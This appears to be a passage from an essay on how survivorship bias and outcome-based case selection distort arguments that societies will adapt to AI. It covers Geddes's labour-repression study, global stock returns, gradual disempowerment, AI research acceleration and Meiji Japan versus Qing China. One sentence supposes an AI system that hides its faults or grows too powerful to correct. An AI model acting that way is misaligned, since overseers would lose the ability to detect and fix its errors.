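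In a review that Chang quotes, the historian Michael Gordin replies that setting the present aside is "unnaturally hard" and valuable for that reason. Chang agrees that it is hard, but since nobody can do it completely, he thinks historians should decide which parts of the present to set aside and say what their history is for. He prefers what he calls "loser's history", which recovers good ideas that the winners dropped.

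Chang seems to have the stronger argument where AI is concerned. Anyone who studies past transitions to learn about AI is doing present-centred history, whether they are looking for successes or failures. A historian worried about AI has a strong reason to look for societies that did badly, so present concerns can help fill gaps in the record as well as create them. Present-centred history becomes a problem when historians use their conclusion to decide which cases count.

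### A scribe against the printing press

Transformer's article on the AI backlash places Filippo de Strata, the Venetian scribe who complained about printers, early in a long line of people who resisted a technology and lost.

Butterfield would object that de Strata is in the story because he resembles a modern critic of AI, and that the story stops too soon. De Strata wanted the authorities to protect readers from indecent books, and they soon took up that cause. In 1515 Pope Leo X banned printing any book without church approval. Venice introduced its own licensing in 1527, Rome published a general list of banned books in 1559, and England's licensing law did not lapse until 1695. Resistance failed to stop the press, but it helped to produce two centuries of censorship. Meanwhile printers produced Luther's pamphlets, his opponents' replies and a bestselling manual for witch-hunters, and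 Europeans fought religious wars that killed millions. De Strata was also right that printing threatened copyists' livelihoods. The short version can make him look silly partly because it leaves out the years in which people were working out how to live with the press.

Mayr's defence still works for the question in Transformer's article, which is whether opponents manage to keep a technology out. The press spread regardless of what the popes decreed, and leaving out the witch-hunts does not change that. It is also fair to judge the press with knowledge that de Strata lacked. The physicist Steven Weinberg, defending Whig history of science in The New York Review of Books, suggested judging ideas and practices, but not individuals, by present standards. By that rule, one can think that Venice was right to let the printers work and still not consider de Strata a fool.

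The omissions matter when someone uses the same story to argue that Europe adapted easily to printing, or that worried people can safely be ignored. Even then, restoring the missing episodes does not show that things turned out badly. The Venetian republic lasted until 1797, books became cheap, and hardly anyone who knows about the religious wars wishes that Gutenberg had failed. Restoring the episodes also does not show that Europe was lucky, since that depends on how easily events could have gone another way. Identifying a story as Whig history shows only that its teller chose the episodes selectively. The story can still be true, but readers need to consider what was left out before they can judge.

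## Survivorship bias and selecting cases by their outcome

Whig historians choose the episodes that led to the present. People can make a similar mistake with whole societies by choosing cases because they had the outcome to be explained. Social scientists call that outcome the dependent variable, and they call the mistake selection on the dependent variable. In survivorship bias, the failures have dropped out of view before anyone looks, whereas a researcher who selects on the dependent variable could have found them but didn't look. The argument from past adaptation is vulnerable to both errors, because some failed societies left few records and others left plenty but are rarely cited.

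### Labour repression and growth

The standard demonstration is the political scientist Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars at the time who wanted to explain why a few developing countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible reasons, for example that a compliant workforce attracts foreign investors.

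But studying five successes can only show what they have in common. If slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often, repression would not explain the difference in growth. To find out, Geddes scored repression in developing countries from 1 to 4, using the US State Department's reports on human rights. Countries with free unions and frequent legal strikes, such as India and Jamaica, scored 1. Countries where the government banned or completely controlled unions, or where violence against workers was very severe, scored 4. She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982, leaving out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars.

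| Countries compared | Relation between repression and growth |
|---|---|
| The five famous successes | None, though all five were fairly repressive |
| Seven East Asian countries | More repression goes with faster growth (*R*² = 0.56) |
| Developing countries in general | Almost none, and slightly negative (*R*² = 0.07) |

*R*² is the share of the variation in growth that differences in repression account for statistically. It is more than half in East Asia but close to zero in the wider set. Geddes also tested the countries at least as developed as South Korea separately, in case the theory applied only to them, and again found no straight-line relation. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a comparison of two variables can miss a relation that other factors hide.

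Choosing cases by region can also select them by outcome, as the East Asian result shows. Incomes in East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing East Asian countries came close to choosing fast-growing ones. Someone who takes most of their examples of technological adaptation from Britain and the United States may likewise be choosing successes without meaning to.

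The date at which a study stops can also affect its conclusion. Geddes's example is the economist Albert Hirschman's work on inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961. Inflation had recently fallen from 33% to 5%, then risen to 10%, and Hirschman suggested that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing up prices was futile. Within little more than a decade, Chile had hyperinflation. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, defend Hirschman, who had also written that the struggle might resolve nothing. They regard a badly timed ending as a risk of ordinary error in either direction rather than a bias. Still, a history of how Europe adjusted to railways and modern artillery would have reached a much more favorable conclusion if it had ended in 1913 rather than 1918.

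### The most successful stock market

For many years, economists estimated long-run returns on shares from American data alone. In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share price indexes for 39 countries going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $100 grows to about $2,350 at the American rate and to about $180 at the median rate.

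The NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that investors elsewhere had lived through financial crises, expropriation, political upheaval and war. It would have been hard to pick the winner in advance. Morningstar (2020) reports that in 1899 Britain had the largest stock market, with a quarter of the world total, and the American market was about the same size as Germany's. By 2020 the American market made up more than half of the world total and Germany's less than 3%.

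The countries differed in many ways besides their luck, so the gap between 4.3% and 0.8% is not a pure measure of survivorship bias. British shares did nearly as well as American ones over the twentieth century, even though the British economy was in relative decline for much of it. But Britain, like the United States, escaped invasion and revolution. An investor estimating share returns in a country that might suffer either needs the other countries' records.

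### Fire, writing and trains

In 2023 two optimists used past technologies to argue that fears about AI are exaggerated. *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, compared these fears to the myth of Prometheus. Andreessen wrote that fire can burn down cities but also became the foundation of civilisation. At the Munk Debate in Toronto, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, listed several past fears: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and some people thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

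The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, and AI is a new technology, so people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. But every technology on these lists turned out well. People who thought hydrogen airships were too dangerous for passengers were right, and so was Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Because the lists leave out such cases, they show only that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that turned out to be safe. Applying that to AI requires assuming AI will be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

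A good reply is that people made these technologies safe. There are far more ways to build an engine badly than to build it well, and early engines often caught fire. Engineers learned from the fires and added firewalls and extinguishers, even in fighter jets, where extra weight hurts performance. On this view, fire and trains are good precedents because people could keep correcting their mistakes, and they may be able to do the same with AI.

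This is a better argument because it explains why things went well. The dispute then becomes whether people will be able to correct their mistakes with AI. They could with fire because everyone can see a fire and the survivors could rebuild, even after one destroyed much of Chicago in 1871. An AI system that hid its faults, or became too powerful for anyone to correct, would be different. Listing AI among technologies that people managed to fix can't settle the question, and neither can listing it with airships, as a pessimist might.

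Optimists can better answer the airship example by pointing out that the societies that built airships coped well, because passengers took aeroplanes instead. Societies coped with leaded petrol too, though only after decades of harm. A list of dangerous inventions is therefore evidence against the claim that warnings are usually wrong, but much weaker evidence against the claim that societies adapt. Testing the second claim requires examples of societies that failed to adapt.

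### When looking only at successes is enough

Geddes's paper set off a long argument among methodologists, and some think she went too far. Collier and Mahoney agree that selecting successes is risky but doubt that her labour example shows it. Selecting successes normally makes a real cause look weaker, as they show with an imaginary study of regional governments. Across all the regions, each extra point of civic engagement goes with 0.77 extra points of government performance. Among the best-performing regions alone, the figure falls to 0.18. A region with little civic engagement gets into that group only if something else, such as wealth, has raised its performance, so engagement seems to matter less. In Geddes's labour data, the link is stronger among the fast-growing East Asian countries, the opposite of what this theory predicts.

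Collier and Mahoney also dispute how she classified some countries. Chile and Argentina count against the theory because they were repressive and grew slowly. But they may have grown slowly because powerful labour movements had earlier helped to cause economic crises, which would fit the theory. Collier and Mahoney think a substantial positive relation between repression and growth would appear if one reclassified these two countries and Uruguay, and put back three East Asian countries that drop out of the comparison of more developed countries.

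That leaves the effect of labour repression uncertain, but it doesn't justify studying only successes. Collier and Mahoney insist that the comparison has to include slow-growing countries. Their point about weakened causes also applies to past adaptation. Someone who studies only societies that adapted will overestimate how often societies adapt. They will probably also underestimate how much good institutions helped, because the badly governed societies in the sample needed something else to adapt, perhaps luck.

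Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, offers a different defence. If a cause is necessary for an outcome, the outcome never occurs without it, so one should test the claim by collecting cases in which the outcome occurred and checking whether the cause was always present. Cases without the outcome don't help, since a necessary cause can be present and still not be enough. Dion points out that several of the scholars Geddes criticised had called labour control a "prerequisite" or something similar. Looking at fast-growing countries was the right way to test that claim.

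Such a test can need surprisingly few cases. Suppose that one starts out thinking it equally likely that a cause is necessary and that it is just a common trait, found in a share *a* of successes anyway. After *n* successes that all have the trait, the probability that it is necessary is

1/(1 + *a*ⁿ)

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a trait is necessary for success. If half of all successes would have the trait even if it weren't necessary, finding it in five successes in a row raises that probability to 97%. If 90% would have it anyway, it takes almost thirty in a row to reach 95%.

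Dion's defence doesn't help the argument from past adaptation, which depends on how often societies that faced a transition adapted to it. A collection of successes can't show that. But successes can help to test one of the pessimists' claims, that ordinary people have kept political power only where their rulers needed them to work, fight or pay taxes. If rulers had this need in every society where people kept power, that is evidence for the claim, but weak evidence, because until recently nearly all rulers needed their people. With *a* at 99%, it would take almost 300 cases to reach 95%. The most informative societies are the few whose rulers could rule without much help from the population.

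Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that the usual problem of selection bias doesn't arise when a researcher studies every case the theory is about. By this standard, a historian can explain how Britain adjusted to steam without studying countries that failed to adjust. The problem appears when someone extends the explanation to a new case, such as AI.

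### Which failures and successes to count

Anyone who adds failures to the list also has to decide which cases are comparable. Geddes faced this problem when testing an argument from Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). Skocpol had argued, from the revolutions in France, Russia and China, that pressure from foreign rivals helps to cause revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries since independence. They suffered eight serious defeats in war, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat.

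Collier and Mahoney object that Skocpol explicitly excluded countries with a colonial past because she expected revolutions there to have different causes. They accept that researchers may narrow a comparison for this kind of reason. An optimist could similarly argue that medieval cities are irrelevant to AI because they had no modern science, as long as the same rule also excludes medieval successes.

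Sekhon (2004) objects that Geddes's evidence is compelling against the claim that foreign threats are necessary for revolution or always cause it, but not against the claim that they make it more likely. A rough calculation shows why. The nine countries had about seventy twenty-year periods of independence between them. Revolution followed one of the eight defeats (about 12%) and occurred in two of the sixty or so other periods (about 3%). Three revolutions are too few to prove anything, but these rates are consistent with defeat making revolution several times more likely. In the same way, most societies could survive most technological transitions even if each transition greatly increased the risk of collapse. To find out whether transitions do increase the risk, one would have to compare how often societies collapse during them with how often they collapse in quieter times.

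In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose that researchers choosing negative cases, those in which an outcome did not occur, include only cases where it was possible. Canada in 1890 did not have a social revolution, but it was never likely to, so we can learn little from it about what prevents revolutions.

The rule matters here because lists of past alarms are full of technologies that could hardly have destroyed a society, such as trains, which people feared would suffocate passengers. Suppose that out of 100 transitions, 80 were harmless and 20 were dangerous, and that 8 of the dangerous ones ended in collapse. The survival rate is 92% for all transitions but 60% for the dangerous ones. If AI could cause a collapse, 60% is the more relevant figure, but someone who thinks AI is harmless will object to leaving out the harmless cases.

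It is also hard to decide in which cases the outcome was possible. *Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a study of state intervention, applies the principle to its own data and finds that the cutoff depends on a subjective choice. Setting it at the median of each supposed cause removed hardly any cases. The appendix also defends keeping doubtful cases, since they usually make a real relation look weaker rather than create a false one. That defense is reasonable when the aim is to find causes, but it is less reassuring for a base rate, because every harmless case changes the rate directly.

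### Robust or lucky survivors

Optimists who treat the survivors as the right sample have to assume that those societies were robust and not just lucky. Two invented populations show how much this assumption matters. Each starts with 100 societies, and 72.5% of them survive the first transition.

In the mixed population, half the societies are robust and survive any transition with a probability of 95%. The other half are fragile and survive with a probability of 50%. Each transition removes more of the fragile ones. After three, about 43 robust societies and 6 fragile ones remain, so the average chance of surviving the next is

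(42.9 × 0.95 + 6.25 × 0.50)/49.1 = 0.89

In the uniform population, every society has a 72.5% chance of surviving each transition. About 38 out of 100 remain after three transitions, and they are no safer than they were at the start.

| Transition | Mixed population: societies facing it | Share that survive | Uniform population: societies facing it | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 72.5% | 100 | 72.5% |
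| Second | 72.5 | 79% | 72.5 | 72.5% |
| Third | 58 | 85% | 53 | 72.5% |
| Fourth | 49 | 89% | 38 | 72.5% |

The survivors of both populations have the same record of three successes in three transitions, so a historian who knew only that record could not tell which population they came from. Laplace's rule of succession would give both groups a 20% chance of failing the fourth transition, but the actual chance is about 11% in the mixed population and 27.5% in the uniform one.

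A full list of the societies that faced each transition would help distinguish the two populations, because the survival rate rises in the mixed population and stays flat in the uniform one. But the list would have to be long. Starting with 100 societies, a uniform population would end up with 49 or more survivors only about 2% of the time. Starting with 20, it would end up with ten or more, the number expected from the mixed population, about a fifth of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

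A rising survival rate could also have other explanations. Later transitions may have been easier, or societies may have learned from earlier ones. Comparing experienced societies with those that faced their first transition late would help to separate these explanations. If the latecomers do as well, the transitions probably got easier, or the latecomers learned from other countries' mistakes. If they do much worse, experience matters or earlier transitions had removed the fragile societies from the experienced group.

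Researchers could also check whether a trait that might make a society robust, such as an efficient tax system, predicted survival. They would need to measure the trait before the transition and include the societies that fell. Geddes gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose states that failed to adopt a military innovation in the sixteenth century lost wars and became parts of other states. By the eighteenth century every surviving state would have the innovation, and even a complete survey of them could not show that it had mattered.

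The survivors themselves provide some evidence. In the mixed population, serious setbacks short of collapse, such as famines or civil wars, should keep hitting the same few fragile societies. In the uniform one, they should be spread roughly at random, so a society that had just had one would be no more likely than its neighbours to have another. Near misses are also evidence, since a society that only narrowly got through three transitions looks more lucky than robust. Humanity's own survival is harder to interpret, because nobody would be around to study the record if humanity had died out.

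## The view that AI removes what made earlier adaptation work

Some people who worry about AI would not be reassured even if a complete historical record showed that nearly every society had adapted to new technologies. They think institutions adjusted to earlier technologies in ways that suited ordinary people because those institutions depended on them. If AI ends that dependence, past adaptation is weak evidence about how institutions will adjust to AI.

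### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. Sometimes people do it deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But most of the time nobody has to intend it. To make a profit, a firm must pay workers and please customers, and to raise revenue and soldiers, a government must keep its people productive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

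Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. A calculator still needs someone who knows which sum to do. If AI can work that out too, displaced workers may have nowhere to move. They would lose their wages, and with them most of their influence as customers. For over a century about 60% of national income went to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of American spending.

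In their argument about states, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers became more responsive as they came to rely on their subjects for taxes and military service. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with automated weapons would not face that risk, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That safeguard would fail if AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology.

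Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would protect people's welfare but reduce their political power. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Competition between states, which optimists credit with ending serfdom, would then favour the governments that handed the most over to machines.

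The historical part of this argument is too simple, because rulers and employers have often needed people and still treated them terribly. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers. After the Black Death made labour scarce, peasants in much of western Europe gained their freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tied them more tightly to the land. Being needed gave workers power only when they could also withhold their labour, by leaving, organising or fighting. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since their conclusion requires only that people rarely keep power for long without being needed.

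### Later versions

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they may be completely right about slow diffusion. But it argues that slow diffusion wouldn't make AI normal, because a change can take decades and still be unlike any before it. The post argues that earlier tools helped people think, whereas AI does the thinking, so electricity may be the wrong reference class.

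The post's most useful example is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and for years he argued that these teams beat the best computers playing alone. By about 2013, the human no longer improved the team's play. Workers could go through the same two stages. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects people to stay useful at first by doing what they are relatively best at, but not in the long run. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that model is roughly right, a decade of rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

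Other writers compare AI to oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for countries whose rulers live off oil or minerals and can neglect their citizens, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI equivalent the "intelligence curse". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to look after people. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The proposal also has the weakness that Kulveit and colleagues identify, since a government that depends on AI taxes has much the same incentives as one that depends on oil.

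### "People said that about every technology"

The most common reply is that people have called every major technology unprecedented, and societies adapted anyway. The claim that AI is different can also become impossible to refute, because if today's systems do little harm, its defenders can always say that the dangerous ones are still to come.

The history of failed warnings is a good reason to distrust anyone who says only that AI is different. Every technology differs from earlier ones in some way, so the claim matters only if the difference affects the reason that societies adapted. Railways, for example, did not make horses redundant, because people and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses grew. An observer in 1900 could have pointed out that horses had remained useful through a century of steam. That past usefulness did not protect them when cars, lorries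 and tractors took over the remaining work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around the First World War to about 3 million by 1960. People should have better prospects than horses did, because they can vote, own property and go on strike.

The charge that nothing could refute the view is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, such as AI's share of national income and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. If AI became far more capable and these measures stayed low for decades, the argument would look much weaker.

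Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions too, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027, which would weaken the forecasting prediction. The post also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates. This is weaker evidence, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

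### Norway and other oil states

A better reply is that institutions can outlast the need that produced them. The Moscow Times' *How Taxes Help Build a Democracy* (2011) describes almost all the world's oil exporters as authoritarian or badly governed, apart from industrial countries such as Norway and Britain. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state took a large part in production, taxed oil heavily and later put much of the money into a fund invested abroad.

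Norway is more relevant to today's rich democracies than Saudi Arabia is because it had elections and courts before it had oil, just as they would have them before AI. But citing Norway alone means choosing a case by its outcome. Venezuela had elected governments for forty years, funded largely by oil, before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled its democracy. Many researchers find that oil harms democracy, while others find no effect, or an effect only in certain periods.

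Norway also still needs its people, so Qatar comes closer to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Its citizens are little more than a tenth of its residents, foreigners do most of the work, and gas revenue funds much of the state. The citizens are among the richest people in the world but have very little say in how it is run. The migrant workers, whom Qatar does need, have even less, partly because employers can easily replace them. Qatar suggests that people nobody needs can live well, at least while a ruler values their loyalty, but not that they can keep political power. It is an imperfect test of that, because Qatari citizens never had much power to lose.

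Norway shows that timing matters, because voters there settled how to control the oil money while the state still depended on them. People today could try to do the same with AI. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they have a realistic way to take those decisions back. Pessimists therefore have to explain why people would let the opportunity pass. Kulveit and colleagues point to competition, and add that economic growth may hide the loss of influence. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics, and people have sometimes agreed to limit competition, for example through arms control and laws against child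 labour.

### What happened to the aristocracy

Some optimists accept that people may lose relative power but deny that this would be so bad. The British aristocracy dominated Parliament in 1800, and by 1911 the House of Lords had lost its veto over most laws. Many aristocratic families sold land, but few starved, and some are still very rich. People might similarly live comfortably off property and pensions in an economy that AI systems mostly run. Some optimists go further and argue that if AI systems matter morally, their gains should count, just as ordinary people's gains count when we judge the aristocracy's decline.

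This reply concedes the main point about political power. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe even if people remain prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who uses the same history to make the opposite point. Millidge argues that landowners started with enormous wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs once industry grew faster than rents.

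The example of British landowners is also selective. Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917, and many fled or died. Chinese landlords fared even worse around 1950. British landowners were safer partly because the industrialists who overtook them also wanted courts to protect property. The landowners could also invest in railways or mine the coal under their own fields. People with savings might be in a similar position if whoever holds power in an AI economy still wants secure property rights. But most people's main asset is their ability to work, which AI would make less valuable.

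### How fast AI is changing

Both sides appeal to evidence about speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing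 over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this result. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose that each contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units while computing power still contributes one means that efficiency must contribute three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra assumes that

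rate of improvement ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easy improvements run out sooner. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

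The rest of the economy looks much more ordinary. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour had grown over the previous year at close to the country's average rate since the 1940s. Growth in the latest quarter was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but quarterly figures vary a lot. An older survey, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, shows how wide use can have little effect. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

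These findings are compatible. METR studied invention at one company, while the productivity figures cover well over a hundred million workers, most of whom do nothing like AI research. Cotra's arithmetic gives the optimists some support, because ten times the labour yields only twice the progress when computing power is short, and a hospital or a building firm has many more bottlenecks. But low productivity growth does not show that AI will keep spreading slowly. Factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors, whereas an AI system that can use a computer as an employee does may fit into an office with much less reorganisation. METR's finding is therefore a good reason not to count on forty years to adjust, though it is not evidence that people are already losing power.

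### Two independent objections

The claim that AI removes the need for people is independent of the survivorship objection. Adding the missing cases to the record could even weaken the case for worrying about AI. If many forgotten states needed their people and still gave them no power, being needed matters less than Kulveit and colleagues think, and people would have less to lose once they are no longer needed.

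Much of the remaining disagreement between optimists and their critics is about what happened in the past and how easily it could have gone differently. They disagree about how many states adopted industrial and military technology, how many disappeared, and whether the people who lost their livelihoods ever shared in the gains. They also disagree about whether the absence of war between great powers since 1945 is due to adaptation or luck, and how close political reforms and nuclear crises came to ending badly. Even people who agree on all of this can disagree about which cases are enough like AI to count.

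## Japan, China and other states facing industrial and military technology

The usual examples of successful adaptation come mostly from western Europe and the United States, where people invented the new machines. In much of the rest of the world, industrial technology arrived on foreign warships, and governments had to master it while foreign powers threatened to take their territory. Optimists can point to one famous success in this group, Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which is often contrasted with China's failure, although China began reforming several years earlier. The contrast rests largely on the war between them in 1894–95, which Japan won easily, to the surprise of most foreigners.

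### The shock and the starting point

Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and made the Qing, China's Manchu rulers, open Shanghai and other ports. When a second war, against Britain and France, began in 1856, the Qing were already fighting the Taiping rebels in a civil war that lasted from 1850 to 1864 and killed at least 20 million people. Japan had a milder shock in 1853, when an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay at Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that the country open itself to trade. Treaties eventually took away both countries' control of tariffs and their right to try foreigners in their own courts.

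In 1850, there was good reason to expect China to build a modern state before Japan. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) describe China in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* as an empire of 14 million square kilometres under a central bureaucracy that chose its officials by examination. Japan was hardly a single state. The shogun, its military ruler, directly governed about 15% of the country. Some 260 lords ran the rest, each with his own army, taxes and laws, and there was no national treasury.

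### Reform and resistance

Four southern domains overthrew Japan's shogun in 1868 and ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor. They abolished the domains, including their own, and disarmed the samurai, the hereditary warriors. By 1873 they had introduced conscription. China's Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861 to 1895 depended much more on provincial governors, who had raised the armies that beat the Taiping rebels. The governors went on to build the arsenals and ships, and China ended up with four regional fleets.

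Taxation developed in the same way. Japan set a national land tax in 1873, at 3% of the land's value, and from 1876 prefectures had to hand their surpluses to the Ministry of Finance. The Qing court let the provinces collect a new tax on goods in transit, the *lijin*, to pay for the Taiping war, and the provinces kept much of the money afterwards. Nobody knows the exact amount, but it was probably large. When a later reform encouraged the provinces to declare hidden revenue, the government's reported income rose from 105 million taels of silver in 1903 to 235 million in 1908.

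Japan announced compulsory schooling for everyone in 1872, while China set up good technical schools beside an education system that still trained young men for the civil service examinations. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman 2004) describes the school at the Fuzhou Navy Yard, where students learned calculus and mechanics but also had to master the Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety*. Of the first 105 students in naval construction, 39 remained at the end of 1873.

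China was ahead of Japan in heavy industry for years. In 1872 the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai built a warship with 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns. Japan's main dockyard, at Yokosuka, built its largest wooden warships only in 1887–88, and two of them had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. According to Elman, Europeans and Japanese at the time generally agreed that the Chinese yards were more advanced until the 1880s. But the Chinese reforms reached little beyond arms and a few large companies. In 1877, amid local unrest, the authorities tore up the country's first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometres long.

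People in both Japan and China resisted change, so popular hostility cannot explain why the two countries diverged. Japanese peasants revolted in 1873–74 against the land tax, the schools and conscription, and in some prefectures they believed the new telegraph lines carried blood to foreigners, who drank it. The government executed ringleaders but also cut the land tax to 2.5% and compulsory schooling from eight years to three. In 1877 it crushed the last major samurai revolt, the Satsuma Rebellion. Chinese crowds attacked missionaries and distrusted railways for similar reasons, but Qing officials often lacked the staff to stop a riot and could only pay compensation afterwards.

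### What observers expected in 1894

In 1894 China and Japan both sent troops to Korea, a Chinese vassal state, during a peasant uprising. Japan refused to withdraw, seized the Korean king in July and was soon at war with China. In *Testing the Self-Strengthening* (1996), the historian Allen Fung writes that the European powers watched the war as a test of the two countries' modernisation programmes.

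Few observers expected Japan to win the Sino-Japanese War of 1894-1895. The foreign press generally predicted that China would win eventually, even after it lost the first clashes. Busselle, in *The United States and the Sino-Japanese War 1894-1895*, quotes the American diplomat Charles Denby Jr., who wrote from Beijing that the war "must inevitably result in the triumph" of China unless other powers interfered. The US Secretary of State, Walter Gresham, thought Japan was stronger at sea but expected a stalemate, because China could send a large army into Korea by land. British and German bankers were tempted to lend China money. The Japanese were nervous, and the emperor would not send messengers to announce the war at the imperial shrines until he had heard of the first victories.

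The forecasts were reasonable judging by ship numbers. China had about 65 large ships and Japan had 32, and China's northern fleet alone was roughly equal to the whole Japanese navy. On 17 September, twelve ships from each side fought near the mouth of the Yalu River. The Chinese ships had thicker armour and fired more metal per salvo, but the Japanese ships were faster and had more quick-firing guns, which fired far more metal over a long exchange. About 15% of Japanese shots hit, compared with about 10% of Chinese ones. Some of the Chinese shells contained cement instead of explosive. A British observer noted that Chinese ships sailed with half their crews while someone drew pay for full crews.

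China's southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war with Japan in 1894. Ten years earlier, a French squadron had attacked the fleet at Fuzhou and sunk nine of its eleven ships, according to The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023). Li Hongzhang, the governor who controlled the northern fleet, had kept his ships out of that battle, and the southern officers withheld theirs in 1894 in revenge.

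The failed forecasts show that Japan's superiority was much less obvious before the war than afterwards. They do not show that Japan won by luck, because these weaknesses already existed. Elman argues that in 1895 both sides began to reinterpret the previous thirty years in light of the result, seeing Japan's reforms as a steady rise and China's as a failure from the start. John Fryer, an English translator at the Jiangnan Arsenal, changed his mind in this way. In 1880 he rejected the idea that English would become a universal language, but in 1895 he wrote that the Chinese language was doomed and English would replace it among the learned. Some historians still judge the whole programme by the war. *Military Education in China, 1842-1895* says that most Westerners thought China had the strategic edge before the war, and then that the war showed the bankruptcy of self-strengthening "with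 striking clarity."

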